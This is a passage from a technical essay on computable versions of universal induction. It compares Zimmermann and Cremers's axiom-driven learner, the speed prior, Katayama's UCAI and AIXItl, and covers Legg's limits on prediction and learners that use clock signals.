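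The function fₙ(n) moves one place up the hierarchy each time n increases by 1, so it eventually outgrows every function in the hierarchy. It is a version of the Ackermann function, which is therefore not primitive recursive. *Unprovability results involving braids* (2007) uses the same argument to show that induction for simple statements cannot prove that the Ackermann function is total.

WKL₀ adds an axiom about infinite paths in trees, but it proves no further functions total. ACA₀ adds the axiom that every set definable by a formula about whole numbers exists, and it proves the same functions total as full Peano arithmetic. Allowing induction for more and more complex statements gives infinitely many systems between RCA₀ and ACA₀. Each proves more functions total than the one before, and the first one above RCA₀ already proves the Ackermann function total.

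ACA₀ cannot prove that the Goodstein function is total. This function gives the number of steps a Goodstein sequence takes to reach 0 from each starting number. To form the sequence, we write the starting number in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well, then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Next we replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it reaches 0 only after about 3 · 2^402,653,211 steps, which is about the size of f₃(3).

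Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove it, as *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) notes. The usual proof assigns to each term an infinite ordinal, a number that extends counting beyond the finite. These ordinals decrease at every step, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end. *Goodstein revisited* uses results that Gerhard Gentzen published in 1936 and 1938 to explain why Peano arithmetic cannot prove the result for a more general version of Goodstein sequences. If it could prove that every such decreasing sequence of ordinals generated by a primitive recursive function ends, it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

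| Axiom system | Functions it proves total | A total function beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | The primitive recursive functions | Ackermann function |
| WKL₀ | The same as RCA₀ | Ackermann function |
| ACA₀ | The same as Peano arithmetic | Goodstein function |

ATR₀ can prove that the Goodstein function is total, but it too cannot prove this for every total computable function. The ladder continues beyond Π¹₁-CA₀, and in their talk Zimmermann and Cremers extend it to large cardinal axioms, which postulate infinite sets so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist.

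The theorem covers more sequences with each stronger axiom system. Suppose some program prints a sequence in a number of steps that grows about as fast as the Ackermann function, and no program prints it within a primitive recursive time bound. By the theorem, Λ(ACA₀) learns this sequence. Zimmermann and Cremers add that Λ(RCA₀) cannot learn it, and conclude that stronger axioms give a stronger learner.

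They give no proof of this negative claim, and the theorem does not imply it, because it only states when the learner succeeds. Whether the claim is true depends on the order in which the learner derives its theorems. RCA₀ cannot prove the Ackermann function total, but it does prove each of the functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … total. An algorithm could list the theorems of RCA₀ so that, for every even n, the nth theorem is the one about fₙ₊₁. The guard function would then be at least fₙ(n) for every n from 2 on. With this list, Λ(RCA₀) learns every sequence that some program prints within fₙ(n) steps, a bound that grows like the Ackermann function.

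So the ladder ranks what the theorem guarantees regardless of the order of theorems. A learner may go beyond this guarantee, and how far depends on a detail the paper leaves open.

### What the axioms contribute

Learning theorists already knew that a bound on running time makes learning possible. Zeugmann's *On the Interplay Between Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions, Complexity Theory* surveys such results, some from the 1970s. One concerns learners that always give an answer and propose only programs for total functions. Such a learner exists for a class of functions exactly when there is a single computable function t such that each function in the class has a program that takes at most t(x) steps on all but finitely many inputs x.

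The guard function is such a t once Σ and the order of its theorems are fixed. The learner could use any other computable function as its limit, and the proof would work the same way for all sequences within that limit. Shane Legg had made a similar point in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considered limiting the time of the machine that generates the data while leaving the predictor's resources unlimited. A simple predictor then learns every such sequence, and Legg concluded that prediction in the limit becomes trivial.

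Zimmermann and Cremers add a way to choose the limit, which improves on picking a number by hand. Nobody has a principled reason to prefer a limit of a million steps to one of two million, whereas mathematicians have studied the standard axiom systems for decades and have reasons to trust them. Σ also supplies limits that few people would think of writing down. But somebody still has to choose Σ, and there is no strongest system to settle on. Somebody also has to choose the order of the theorems, which affects both what the learner can learn and how long it has to wait for a useful limit. Their approach therefore reduces the arbitrariness they object to in Hutter's agent and makes it easier to discuss, but does not eliminate it.

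### What the paper leaves out

The theorem applies only to sequences that a program prints exactly. With probability 1, no program prints the sequence produced by flipping a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Solomonoff induction would learn to predict heads with a probability of 90%. Zimmermann and Cremers expect their results to extend to random sources and irrational probabilities, but leave this to future research.

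They also give no limit on the number of errors. The error bound for Solomonoff induction depends on every program having a fixed share of the mixture from the start. Λ(Σ) does not meet this condition, because a program has no weight while it is suspended or still too long for the list.

The earlier count of wrong predictions provides a partial substitute. A wrong guess means the learner gave the wrong bit a probability of at least ½, and these probabilities add up to at most 2/c after step n₁, so there can be at most 4/c wrong guesses from then on. For program P in the example, c is 1/16, so the limit is 64. This limit doubles with each additional bit of program length and with each return from suspension, while the limit for Solomonoff induction rises by only one for each additional bit. Before n₁ there is no limit. The learner may be wrong every time until Σ has proved the theorem it needs,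 which may be billions of places down the list.

Λ(Σ) predicts but does not act. The paper begins with an agent that exchanges percepts and actions with its environment, but its definitions and theorem include no actions or rewards. Zimmermann and colleagues returned to agents in the 2015 paper on Gödel agents. Given a family of agents, a family of environments and a score for each pairing, they define an agent's loss in an environment as the best score any agent in the family achieves there minus the agent's own score. A Gödel agent is one whose maximum loss across the environments is smallest.

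For example, suppose one agent scores 10 in a first environment and 0 in a second, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 7 and 6. The first two agents each have a maximal loss of 10. The third has a maximal loss of only 4, so it is the Gödel agent. Zimmermann and colleagues show that a Gödel agent exists whenever the family of agents is finite and the scores are bounded, but they do not say how to find it. To avoid an arbitrary horizon, they suggest scoring some agents by the probability of never entering certain bad states.

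The 2015 paper cites the earlier one only for its result about learners that share a clock with their environment. It models both agents and environments as finite-state machines and contains no axiom system, guard function or proof search, so it does not extend Λ(Σ) to actions.

Nobody else seems to have extended it either. Zimmermann writes on a personal web page that the focus moved from making universal induction computable to making it efficient, which includes finding a standard universal machine and studying running times on inputs of realistic size. The publications listed there include no later work on Σ-driven learners. In the Mathematical Research Data Initiative's database, the only work listed as citing *Making Solomonoff induction effective* is Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper on the computability of Solomonoff induction.

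Later work takes different approaches to related questions. Hölzl, Jain and Stephan (2015), in *Inductive Inference and Reverse Mathematics*, also connect learning with the strength of axioms, but they ask which axioms are needed to prove theorems about learning, not what a learner can do with given axioms. They do not cite Zimmermann and Cremers. Kusum deals with the same obstacle as the guard function does, but uses oracles instead of proofs.

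## What each computable method can learn and what it misses

The time-limited mixture permanently excludes slow programs, while the Σ-driven learner suspends them until an axiom system justifies giving them more time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, keeps every program but gives slow ones less weight. Susumu Katayama's agent UCAI draws its environments from a programming language in which every program halts. Neither proposal limits program length or searches for proofs.

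### The speed prior

Solomonoff's weights ignore running time. A program that takes a billion years to print the data counts as much as one of the same length that takes a second. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, finds this implausible if a machine generated the data, because machines have limited resources and some outputs are much harder to compute than others. He therefore postulates that the strings no method can compute within t steps have a total probability of at most order 1/t.

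He derives the speed prior from a random procedure with this property. The procedure builds a program bit by bit from coin tosses and starts with a budget of one step. When the budget runs out, another toss either doubles it or ends the run. Each new bit of the program halves the budget. The speed prior S_Fast(x) is the probability that the program's output starts with x.

Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that up to a constant factor

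S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. The length ℓ(p) counts twice because a longer program is less likely to come up and also gets a smaller budget. Filan and colleagues propose a variant that counts it once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x).

In the toy example from the first section, the 3-bit program A predicts a 0 and the 5-bit program B predicts a 1. If A takes two seconds and B takes one, S_Kt gives them weights in the ratio 1/16 to 1/32, so the probability of a 0 is 2/3. Under S_Fast it is 8/9. If A takes a year, the probability of a 0 under S_Kt is only about one in eight million, but A is still in the mixture. If the next bit is a 0, B drops out and A gets all the weight. A mixture with a one-minute limit would have no program left, because the limit excludes A.

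The speed prior thus needs no fixed t, which avoids the arbitrary limits that Zimmermann and Cremers object to. The rate of discounting is still a choice, because dividing by t² instead of t would also satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate.

### How many errors the speed prior makes

The direct count that limits Solomonoff induction to K wrong guesses also works for S_Kt. If a program p prints the sequence, the number of wrong guesses in the first n bits is at most

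ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x₁…xₙ).

Suppose p has 100 bits and needs n² steps to print the first n bits. Solomonoff induction makes at most 100 errors in total, while S_Kt makes at most 139 in the first million bits and 179 in the first trillion. The S_Kt bound keeps rising, so it allows errors to continue forever, but they would have to become extremely rare. Filan and colleagues prove such a logarithmic bound for both priors on every sequence that some program prints in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of n steps).

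The bound is weaker for slower programs. If a program takes 2^√n steps, the bound allows 1,100 errors in the first million bits, which is still a small fraction. If it takes 2^n steps, the bound allows an error on every bit.

S_Kt can also predict random sources, such as a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, if a program can compute their probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time. In n predictions, it makes at most on the order of √(n log n) more errors than a forecaster who knows the source. Filan and colleagues could not prove this for S_Fast and suspect that it is false. A program that prints a series of random tosses has to store information about them, so its length grows with the data. S_Fast counts this length twice and so gives the data roughly the square of their true probability. The resulting bound on additional errors grows in proportion to n.

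In 1989 Vladimir Vovk had already described a predictor for sources with easily computed probabilities. Its user must choose a polynomial time limit in advance, and the predictor may fail on sources that need more time, whereas S_Kt covers all polynomial time limits at once.

### What the speed prior costs

To approximate either prior, Filan and colleagues run programs in phases. In phase i, every program p of at most i bits gets 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps, and the first k phases together take about k · 2^(k+1) steps. After k phases, the programs not yet counted add at most 2^(−k) to S_Fast. An n-bit string has an S_Fast value of at least about 2^(−2n), because some program stores the string, so about 2n phases are enough. The total time is on the order of 2^(2n), ignoring smaller factors.

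S_Kt takes much longer to compute because it discounts long programs less. There are so many long programs that those missing after k phases may still contribute about 2/k. The method therefore needs at least about 2^n phases for some n-bit strings, and the number of steps is exponential in the number of phases. For some strings of only 20 bits, the number of steps has more than 600,000 digits.

If some program p prints the sequence in polynomial time, S_Fast can also predict the next bit in polynomial time, because the data have a much higher prior probability and fewer phases are enough. The constant factor is on the order of 2^(2ℓ(p)), or about 10^60 for a 100-bit program. S_Kt still takes exponential time on such a sequence, but it has the wider guarantee.

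No algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time on all strings. If one could, a program could also compute, in polynomial time, the sequence in which each bit is the one to which the prior assigns lower probability. By the error bound, the prior would make only logarithmically many errors on this sequence, but the sequence is constructed so that every prediction is wrong.

The difficulty seems to extend to ordinary data, such as the output of a cipher. Suppose a fast program generates bits from a secret 128-bit key. The program is as long as the key plus the cipher's code, so S_Kt would soon predict the bits almost perfectly. If the cipher is secure, no feasible computation can do this, so nobody can feasibly compute S_Kt on this data. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes a more general connection, roughly that programs can compute time-bounded universal distributions efficiently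 if and only if one-way functions don't exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography assumes they exist.

### UCAI: environments that always halt

Katayama keeps AIXI's formula but replaces Turing machine programs with programs in a language that rules out infinite loops, such as a typed lambda calculus. The rules of such a calculus allow only programs whose structure guarantees that they finish. A program of length ℓ still has weight 2^(−ℓ), and ℓ has no limit.

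Katayama's first theorem states that a computer can calculate the expected reward of each action to any desired accuracy. This is possible because every environment program finishes, and programs beyond a certain length have so little total weight that they can change the result only slightly.

For example, suppose the total reward is at most 1. Suppose also that programs of up to 20 bits contribute 0.40 to the value of moving left and 0.45 to the value of moving right, and that all longer programs together weigh at most 0.01. Moving left is then worth at most 0.41 and moving right at least 0.45, so the agent can move right without running any longer program. If the contributions were 0.400 and 0.405, it would have to run longer programs. If the true values were equal, it would keep running longer programs forever.

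The second theorem solves this last problem. Katayama reduces the weight of each program by a small random fraction, for example at most 2^(−64). The language must also allow conditional instructions, so that some environments treat the two actions differently. An exact tie then has probability zero, so the agent reaches a decision with probability 1. Katayama calls this agent Unlimited Computable AI, or UCAI. The theorem gives no limit on how long a decision takes. If there is a deadline, the agent can choose among the actions that look best at the accuracy it has reached so far.

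Katayama gives a good reason to accept the exclusion of programs that may run forever. The physical world can simulate a Turing machine, but it does so over many cycles, with the tape as a physical object. Nobody expects the world to complete an arbitrarily long computation between one action and the next percept, so a language whose programs always finish each cycle can describe it.

### Whether UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl

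Katayama claims that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl because its language can simulate a Turing machine with any time limit t and because it has no length limit l. Both reasons rest on the confusion described earlier between AIXItl and the agent with the time-limited mixture. UCAI does cover more environments than that agent, since for any l and t its mixture includes all the environments within those limits and infinitely many others.

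Hutter's AIXItl is more general than UCAI in that it counts all the environments in ξ, including those that no halting language can express. But UCAI needs no proofs, and it maximises expected reward under its own mixture, while AIXItl only selects the highest provable claim. If the best policy needs more than t steps per cycle, UCAI may find the right action where AIXItl cannot.

Katayama also argues that UCAI does better than the time-limited mixture under a deadline, because it can use the available time to run more environment programs and skip long ones that would not change the decision. Neither UCAI nor AIXItl is more powerful in general. UCAI still needs the brute-force planning that led Hutter to reject the time-limited mixture for agents. In chess, AIXItl could instead copy a policy that examines only promising moves, if a high enough value could be proved for that policy.

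### Four kinds of sequence

AIXItl and UCAI choose actions, while the other methods only predict. We can compare them by treating an agent's action as a guess at the next bit and rewarding each correct guess. M_p* does not need a separate entry because it computes the same predictions as the program it starts from.

All the predictors learn a sequence generated by a short, fast program, such as 010101…, provided l and t are large enough for that program and Σ proves that a suitable time bound is total. AIXItl also needs a policy that can justify a high claim with a short proof. UCAI includes the sequence in its mixture, but Katayama does not prove that the agent learns. For a pure predictor with UCAI's weights, the direct count limits the number of wrong guesses to the length of the shortest program for the sequence in the halting language, while the Σ-driven learner has no such limit.

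**A fast program longer than l.** The time-limited mixture and AIXItl can sometimes learn a sequence even when every program that prints it is longer than l. Suppose a block of a million random bits repeats forever and l = 1,000. No program within l prints this sequence, but a short program can assign a probability of ½ to each of the first million bits and then predict that they repeat. The time-limited mixture contains this program, and AIXItl can use a similar policy if t is large enough. Both methods fail if the sequence comes from a secure cipher with a 2,000-bit key, because no program within reasonable limits predicts its output. The speed prior, UCAI and Λ(Σ) all include the long program that contains the key, but finding the key by trying all the possibilities would take up to 2^2000 attempts.

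Let the nth bit be 1 if n is prime and 0 otherwise. Known primality tests take longer as n grows, so a program that uses one eventually exceeds any fixed time limit t per bit. The time-limited mixture and AIXItl can then no longer use that program, although a simple program that always predicts 0 still does well, since only about one number in 21 is prime near a billion. The speed prior learns the sequence with logarithmically many errors because the total time is polynomial. Λ(Σ) learns it if Σ proves a bound on the total time, such as n³, and UCAI's language can express it if the language allows ordinary bounded loops.

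For sequences that take 2^n steps or more, the speed prior's bound no longer guarantees anything, but Λ(Σ) and UCAI can still cover some of them. Which ones they cover depends on the axioms Σ for Λ(Σ) and on the language for UCAI. Kurt Gödel's System T, for example, is a typed language that expresses exactly the functions that Peano arithmetic proves total. If UCAI uses System T and Σ is Peano arithmetic, UCAI's mixture contains exactly the sequences that the generator-predictor theorem covers. This follows from the earlier construction that turns any program with a provably total time bound into one that provably never stops.

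If computing a sequence takes a running time that outgrows every function Σ proves total, no method here is guaranteed to learn it, unless UCAI uses a language that goes beyond Σ. Λ(Σ) may still learn some of these sequences if the theorems come in a favourable order, but not those for which every program's running time exceeds the guard function from some point on.

The table assumes that no simpler or faster program predicts the sequence equally well.

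| Method | Output | Short, fast program | Fast program longer than l | Growing time per bit | Time beyond Σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited mixture | Prediction | Learns | Fails | Fails once t is too small | Fails |
| AIXItl | Action | Can succeed if a policy has a proof | Fails | Fails once t is too small | Fails |
| Speed prior | Prediction | Few errors | Few errors | Few errors if the total time is polynomial | No guarantee |
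| UCAI | Action | In its mixture | In its mixture | In its mixture if the language can express it | Depends on the language |
| Λ(Σ) | Prediction | Learns | Learns | Learns if Σ proves a bound total | No guarantee |

### The sequence that defeats each method

By Putnam's argument, each method in the table fails on the computable sequence that inverts its predictions. The methods leave out these sequences for different reasons.

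The time-limited mixture does not include the sequence that inverts its predictions, because computing that sequence takes too long. A program for it consists of fixed code plus the numbers l and t, so it is shorter than l if l is large. But it has to run up to 2^l programs for t steps each, which takes far longer than t. If we raise t to this amount, the new mixture includes the sequence, but inverting the new mixture's predictions takes about 2^l times longer again. The same happens with AIXItl when the correct bit is always the opposite of its guess.

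For S_Fast, computing the inverted sequence takes on the order of 2^(2n) steps, and the error bound guarantees nothing for times that long. For UCAI, a program can calculate the mixture accurately enough to find the less likely bit, and it halts for every bit. UCAI's language cannot express this program, since otherwise the mixture would contain the sequence and learn it. A halting language therefore always leaves out some programs that halt.

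Λ(Σ) misses some computable sequences because Σ cannot prove that the required time bounds are total. One example is the sequence z that inverts Λ(Σ)'s predictions. A program can print z because Λ(Σ) always finishes its calculations. If Σ could prove that some bound on this program's running time is total, Λ(Σ) would learn z by the generator-predictor theorem. This is impossible because z contradicts every prediction Λ(Σ) makes, so Σ has no such proof.

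We can now add an axiom to Σ stating that every function Σ proves total really is total. The axiom is true because Zimmermann and Cremers only allow axiom systems whose theorems about totality are true. The stronger system, Σ′, can prove that the guard function of Λ(Σ) is total and so that Λ(Σ) always finishes. Σ′ therefore has a suitable bound for z, and Λ(Σ′) learns z. But Λ(Σ′) fails on another sequence, z′, which requires a third system. Combining all the systems in this series does not end the series, because an algorithm can list the combined axioms, and the learner that uses them fails on its own inverted sequence.

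### Legg's theorems

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg measured how much information a predictor must contain to avoid such failures. He says a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors, however much time and data it needs.

A program can make a predictor p wrong every time by running p and outputting the opposite of each bit it predicts. This program consists of p and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence it outputs is at most a constant number of bits more complex than p. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least n minus a constant. Legg's predictors give definite guesses, but the argument also applies to predictors that give probabilities if the program outputs the bit to which p assigns the lower probability.

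Legg also showed that such predictors exist and can be only slightly longer than n bits. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that keep printing forever. To predict bit k + 1, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then takes the first of these, in a fixed order, whose output matches the first k bits of the data, and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever can print k + 1 bits, so after h programs have done so, no others will and the predictor can stop waiting. For n = 1,000, writing h into the predictor takes about 1,021 bits.

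No algorithm can compute h for every n, and Legg proved that mathematical proof does not overcome this limit in general. For any suitable axiom system, there is a number m such that for n > m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a predictor and then print it. That program would consist of fixed code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so the predictor's complexity would be far below n, contradicting the first theorem.

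Legg estimates m at around 1,000 for reasonable axiom systems and universal machines. The theorem as stated requires only that the system be consistent, but the proof also requires the system's theorems about predictors to be true. Otherwise, the search might print a predictor that does not work.

### Limits and axioms as information

These theorems apply to AIXItl, which consists of fixed code plus three numbers. With l = 1,000, t = 10^12 and l_P = 10^6, writing down the numbers takes about 70 bits. If we raise l to a million, AIXItl considers vastly more policies, but its description grows by only about 10 bits. The complexity up to which it could learn every sequence therefore also rises by at most about 10 bits. The other sequences it gains are scattered among ones it still misses.

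The missing information is how long to wait. Let T be a time limit by which every program of at most l bits that ever prints a thousand bits has done so. Anyone who knew T could run all programs of at most l bits for T steps and be certain that any that had not yet printed a thousand bits never would. This would answer so many questions about halting that T must itself have a complexity of roughly l bits. A round number such as 10^12 has a short description, so it is too small once l is large. Legg's h contains the same kind of information in another form.

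*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) draws a similar distinction for anytime algorithms. An approximation of universal induction can compete with every short, fast predictor if it runs longer by a factor exponential in the predictor's length. An anytime algorithm can achieve substantial further gains only after a time comparable to the busy beaver numbers. The busy beaver number for a given length is the longest time a program of that length can run before halting, and it grows faster than any computable function of the length.

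Axioms can describe large time limits much more compactly than ordinary numbers can. Adding one short axiom to Σ gives Σ′, whose guard function eventually exceeds every limit that Σ could justify. But Λ(Σ) consists only of fixed code and a program that lists the theorems of Σ. For Peano arithmetic, that program probably needs no more than a few thousand bits. To learn all sequences of complexity up to a million, Λ(Σ) would need axioms with about a million bits of information.

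This does not contradict the generator-predictor theorem, which covers sequences of any complexity as long as some program prints them quickly enough. Legg also proved that one fixed predictor learns every sequence that some program prints in fewer than 2^n steps from some point on. A sequence that only complex predictors can learn must therefore be extremely slow to compute. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. For sequences that a real machine could generate, a shortage of information is not the reason, because a short predictor is enough.

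Computing time is the greater obstacle for such sequences. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann point out in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (2008) that the first theorem also holds for complexity measures that include running time, because inverting a bit takes almost no computation. A predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity on such a measure must therefore have at least about that complexity itself. Legg's fixed predictor is short, but to predict one bit after seeing n bits, it may have to run about 2^n programs for 2^(n+1) steps each.

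## Whether the learner and its environment share a clock

In the models described so far, a learner can measure time only by counting the bits it has observed, so it cannot tell whether the latest bit took a second or a year to arrive. Zimmermann and Cremers trace the incomputability of Solomonoff induction to this missing information. In their 2012 paper, they argued that a computable learner with a clock can learn everything a program can generate. They developed the idea in the chapter *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence and Effective Universal Induction* in *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (von Braun, Archer and colleagues, 2021).

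### Taking turns

Hutter models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines that take turns, so each machine pauses while the other computes. Zimmermann and Cremers call this an asynchronous framework. Katayama often writes "interaction step" instead of "time step" to make clear that these cycles are not computing steps.

Hutter defends the separation of data from computing time as one of the theory's key insights. It lets us ask how many observations an agent needs without asking how long its calculations take. But it also discards useful evidence about how long the data took to arrive. In the earlier toy example, the 3-bit program A takes a year to print the data, while programs B and C take a second. A learner that received the data within a minute, and knew how fast the environment's machine ran, could rule out A. Without a clock, the learner has to give A most of the weight.

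A long period without input is also informative, but in the asynchronous framework the learner waits for the next bit and cannot register how long it has waited.

### Synchronous sequences

Zimmermann and Cremers call a sequence *synchronous* if some program p prints it at a steady average rate. In terms of the generator time function, there must be a constant C with

G_p(n) ≤ C · n for every n.

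Individual bits may still take a long time. A program could pause for n steps before the nth bit whenever n is a power of two, because the pauses up to the nth bit total fewer than 2n steps. A program that needs n² steps for its first n bits does not meet the condition, though a faster program for the same sequence may.

Moving a program to another universal machine can increase its running time by a logarithmic factor, so the 2021 chapter allows a time of c · n · log n. The function n² eventually exceeds this for every c. With c = 1,000 and base-2 logarithms, it does so from about 13,750 bits on. RCA₀, the weakest of the five standard axiom systems, proves that n² is total. By the generator-predictor theorem, Λ(RCA₀) therefore learns every synchronous sequence, whatever the value of c.

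This result means that stronger axioms don't help with such sequences. Even RCA₀ is unnecessary, because a learner with n² built in as its guard function learns all synchronous sequences without searching for proofs. It also wastes less time than Λ(RCA₀), whose guard function grows far faster than n².

### Adding clock signals

Most computable sequences do not obviously have a program this fast. Zimmermann and Cremers therefore have the learner add clock signals to its data. It counts its own computing steps and inserts the pair 00 at regular intervals. It records an observed 0 as 10 and an observed 1 as 11. In the slides for their talk, Zimmermann and Cremers show the sequence

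10 00 00 10 11 00 10 10.

The data bits are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Two ticks passed between the first and second bits, and one between the third and fourth.

The encoded sequence is synchronous no matter how slowly the data are generated. Let p be any program that generates the data. Another program can run p, print 00 after every million steps of p, and print 10 or 11 whenever p prints a bit. However slow p is, this second program prints at least two bits per million steps of p, so its first n bits take at most about 500,000 · n steps, apart from a constant factor for running p and counting.

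The clock signals also raise the time limit while the learner waits. Suppose p needs 2^k steps for its kth data bit, or about 2.2 × 10^12 steps for the first 40. Without a clock, a guard of n² allows only 1,600 steps after 40 bits. With a tick every million steps, the learner has recorded about 4.4 million encoded bits by the time p produces its 40th data bit. The guard then allows 1.9 × 10^13 steps, about nine times as many as p has taken.

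Zimmermann and Cremers conclude that, within the synchronous framework, a computable learner can learn in the limit every sequence that a program generates. This includes the sequence from a program that stops printing, since its encoding continues as 00 00 00 … forever. The learner predicts ticks, which is correct for as long as the program prints nothing, and never has to decide whether another data bit will come.

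### What happens to Putnam's sequence

The theorem seems to contradict Putnam's argument that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg suggests that other learning problems can be encoded as predicting bits, and clock signals are an encoding of this kind. Putnam's argument therefore also applies to a learner with a clock.

Let L be the learner with the guard n², and let z be the sequence that contradicts each of its predictions. L therefore fails on z. The sequence is computable, but a program that prints it by running L may need up to 2^n · n² steps for the nth bit. If z were synchronous, L would learn it, so z is not synchronous and the theorem does not cover it.

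If an environment generates z and the learner adds clock signals, L receives and learns a different sequence, in which long runs of ticks separate the data bits. The bits of z contradict the predictions L makes from the earlier bits of z alone, but not those it makes when it also sees the ticks.

An environment could instead try to contradict the learner's predictions about the encoded sequence. To contradict the prediction for position M, it must finish running L on the preceding M − 1 bits before position M is due. It has only about 500,000 · M steps to do this, but L may need up to 2^M · M² steps. If the environment takes longer, more ticks appear and the prediction it has calculated is no longer relevant.

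The new assumption is that any extra time the environment takes appears in the data as a delay. The learner now predicts when each data bit will arrive as well as its value.

L avoids contradiction only because it is slow. Suppose a predictor P takes at most D steps per prediction on average. A program can run P and print the opposite of each prediction in about D steps per bit. The resulting sequence is synchronous, and P gets every bit wrong. So no predictor with a fixed limit on its average time per prediction can learn all synchronous sequences. The argument also works for encoded sequences if the environment computes sufficiently faster than the learner, which the definition of synchrony permits because C can be any constant.

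Legg had suggested in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the only reasonable way forward might be to restrict both the generator and the predictor, and to study how quickly the predictor learns. The synchronous framework restricts only the generator. Restricting both to a fixed average time per bit makes universal learning impossible again.

### Whether the learner keeps up

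The procedure that Zimmermann and Cremers describe leaves a very large gap between the learner and its clock. At step n, the learner tests up to 2^n programs for up to n² steps each. Suppose it performs a billion steps per second and adds a tick every million steps, or once per millisecond. If the first bits are all ticks, the limits are as follows.

| Encoded bits | Time they cover | Steps for the next prediction | Time for the next prediction |
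|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 milliseconds | 10^12 | 16 minutes |
| 40 | 20 milliseconds | 1.8 × 10^15 | 20 days |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | 2.8 × 10^18 | 89 years |

During step 30, almost two million more encoded bits arrive. The learner has to store them for later processing, and the backlog grows with every step. These figures are upper limits, since many programs stop early and the learner could resume programs instead of restarting them. But the number of programs it has to consider can still double with each additional bit.

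A different schedule would reduce the computation needed at each step. The proof only requires every program to join the list at some point, so the learner could admit programs of at most log₂ n bits at step n. It would then test at most n programs for n² computation steps each, or n³ in total. Step 30 would take only 27,000 computation steps. The learner would keep pace for the first 79 encoded bits and then fall behind, though much more slowly than before. However, useful programs would take longer to join the list. A 100-bit program would join only after 2^100 bits, which at 2,000 bits per second takes more than a billion times the present age of the universe.

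A late learner can sometimes catch up by predicting far ahead. Once it has identified the sequence 010101…, it can work out the billionth bit without computing the earlier bits. If the sequence has no such shortcut, the learner has to run the generating program faster than the environment does to catch up.

For some sequences, timely predictions are impossible in principle. If the environment computes faster than the learner, it can run the learner's calculation, finish first, and print the opposite of the predicted bit. The theorem counts a prediction as successful even if the learner completes it long after the bit appears.

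### The authors' caveats

Zimmermann and Cremers ended their talk by announcing that effective universal induction is possible, but they are more cautious in 2021. They illustrate the theorem with a universe that a Turing machine can describe. A learner in the synchronous framework would converge to that universe's "theory of everything", but they add four caveats.

- Nobody would know when the learner had found the theory, or how close its current predictions were to the truth.
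- The theory might take so long to evaluate that its predictions would arrive after the events. Zimmermann and Cremers call this the "postdiction problem".
- Knowing the rules of a universe does not settle every question about it. Langton's ant, for example, moves over a grid according to a few simple rules, but no general method determines whether it will eventually build a certain repetitive path called a highway.
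- The universe might contain infinitely much information. A Turing machine that starts with an infinite random sequence on its work tape can follow computable rules and still print a sequence that no program can generate.

They conclude that the result has "no immediate practical implications", though it may help research on learners that are both general and efficient.

The second caveat concerns the time needed to run the correct theory, but a learner must first find that theory, and the table shows how long the search can take. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) points out that an environment that simulates an agent necessarily has greater capacity than the agent. A learner inside the universe therefore could not run a complete model of it at full speed, even if it knew all the rules.

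The fourth caveat also arises in a more ordinary case. Suppose a sensor reports 0, 1, 0, 1, … but a random delay of one or two ticks precedes each report. The data bits alone are easy to learn. But the encoded sequence also records the random delays, so with probability 1 no program prints it, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Adding a clock can thus move a simple sequence outside the theorem's scope, at least until someone extends the theorem to random sources.

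Zimmermann and Cremers also exclude a "malicious environment" that slows the learner down more and more. The same problem can arise without malice if the environment's computers become faster while the learner's do not. The environment then performs more and more steps between two ticks, so the encoded sequence may not be synchronous. If the number of steps per tick grows exponentially, a guard of n² may be too small, but RCA₀ also proves that much faster-growing functions are total, including ones that are large enough.

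### Environments that wait and environments that do not

AIXItl belongs to the asynchronous framework, but unlike the learner with a clock, it has a fixed response time. In the earlier example with 20-bit policies, every action takes about 17 minutes, however long the history is. The environment waits during this time and during the far longer setup before the first action.

In practice the environment often changes while the agent computes. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) models this case with an environment that advances one frame at fixed intervals and applies whatever action the agent has submitted, or a default such as doing nothing. An agent with a constant delay is a special case, and AIXItl would fit it once its setup was complete. One could also choose t to meet a deadline. On a machine that performs a billion steps per second, with l = 20 and a deadline of one second, each policy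 would get about 950 steps.

Even a fixed delay can be fatal to a robot. Hutter mentions that its battery may go flat before it has learned to recharge, ending all future rewards. In the turn-taking model, the robot's deliberation does not drain the battery unless the environment program subtracts some energy each cycle. Russell and Subramanian make the value of an action depend on when the agent executes it, and they analyse fixed deadlines, random deadlines and a constant penalty per unit of time. Zimmermann and Cremers's criterion for learning includes nothing comparable.

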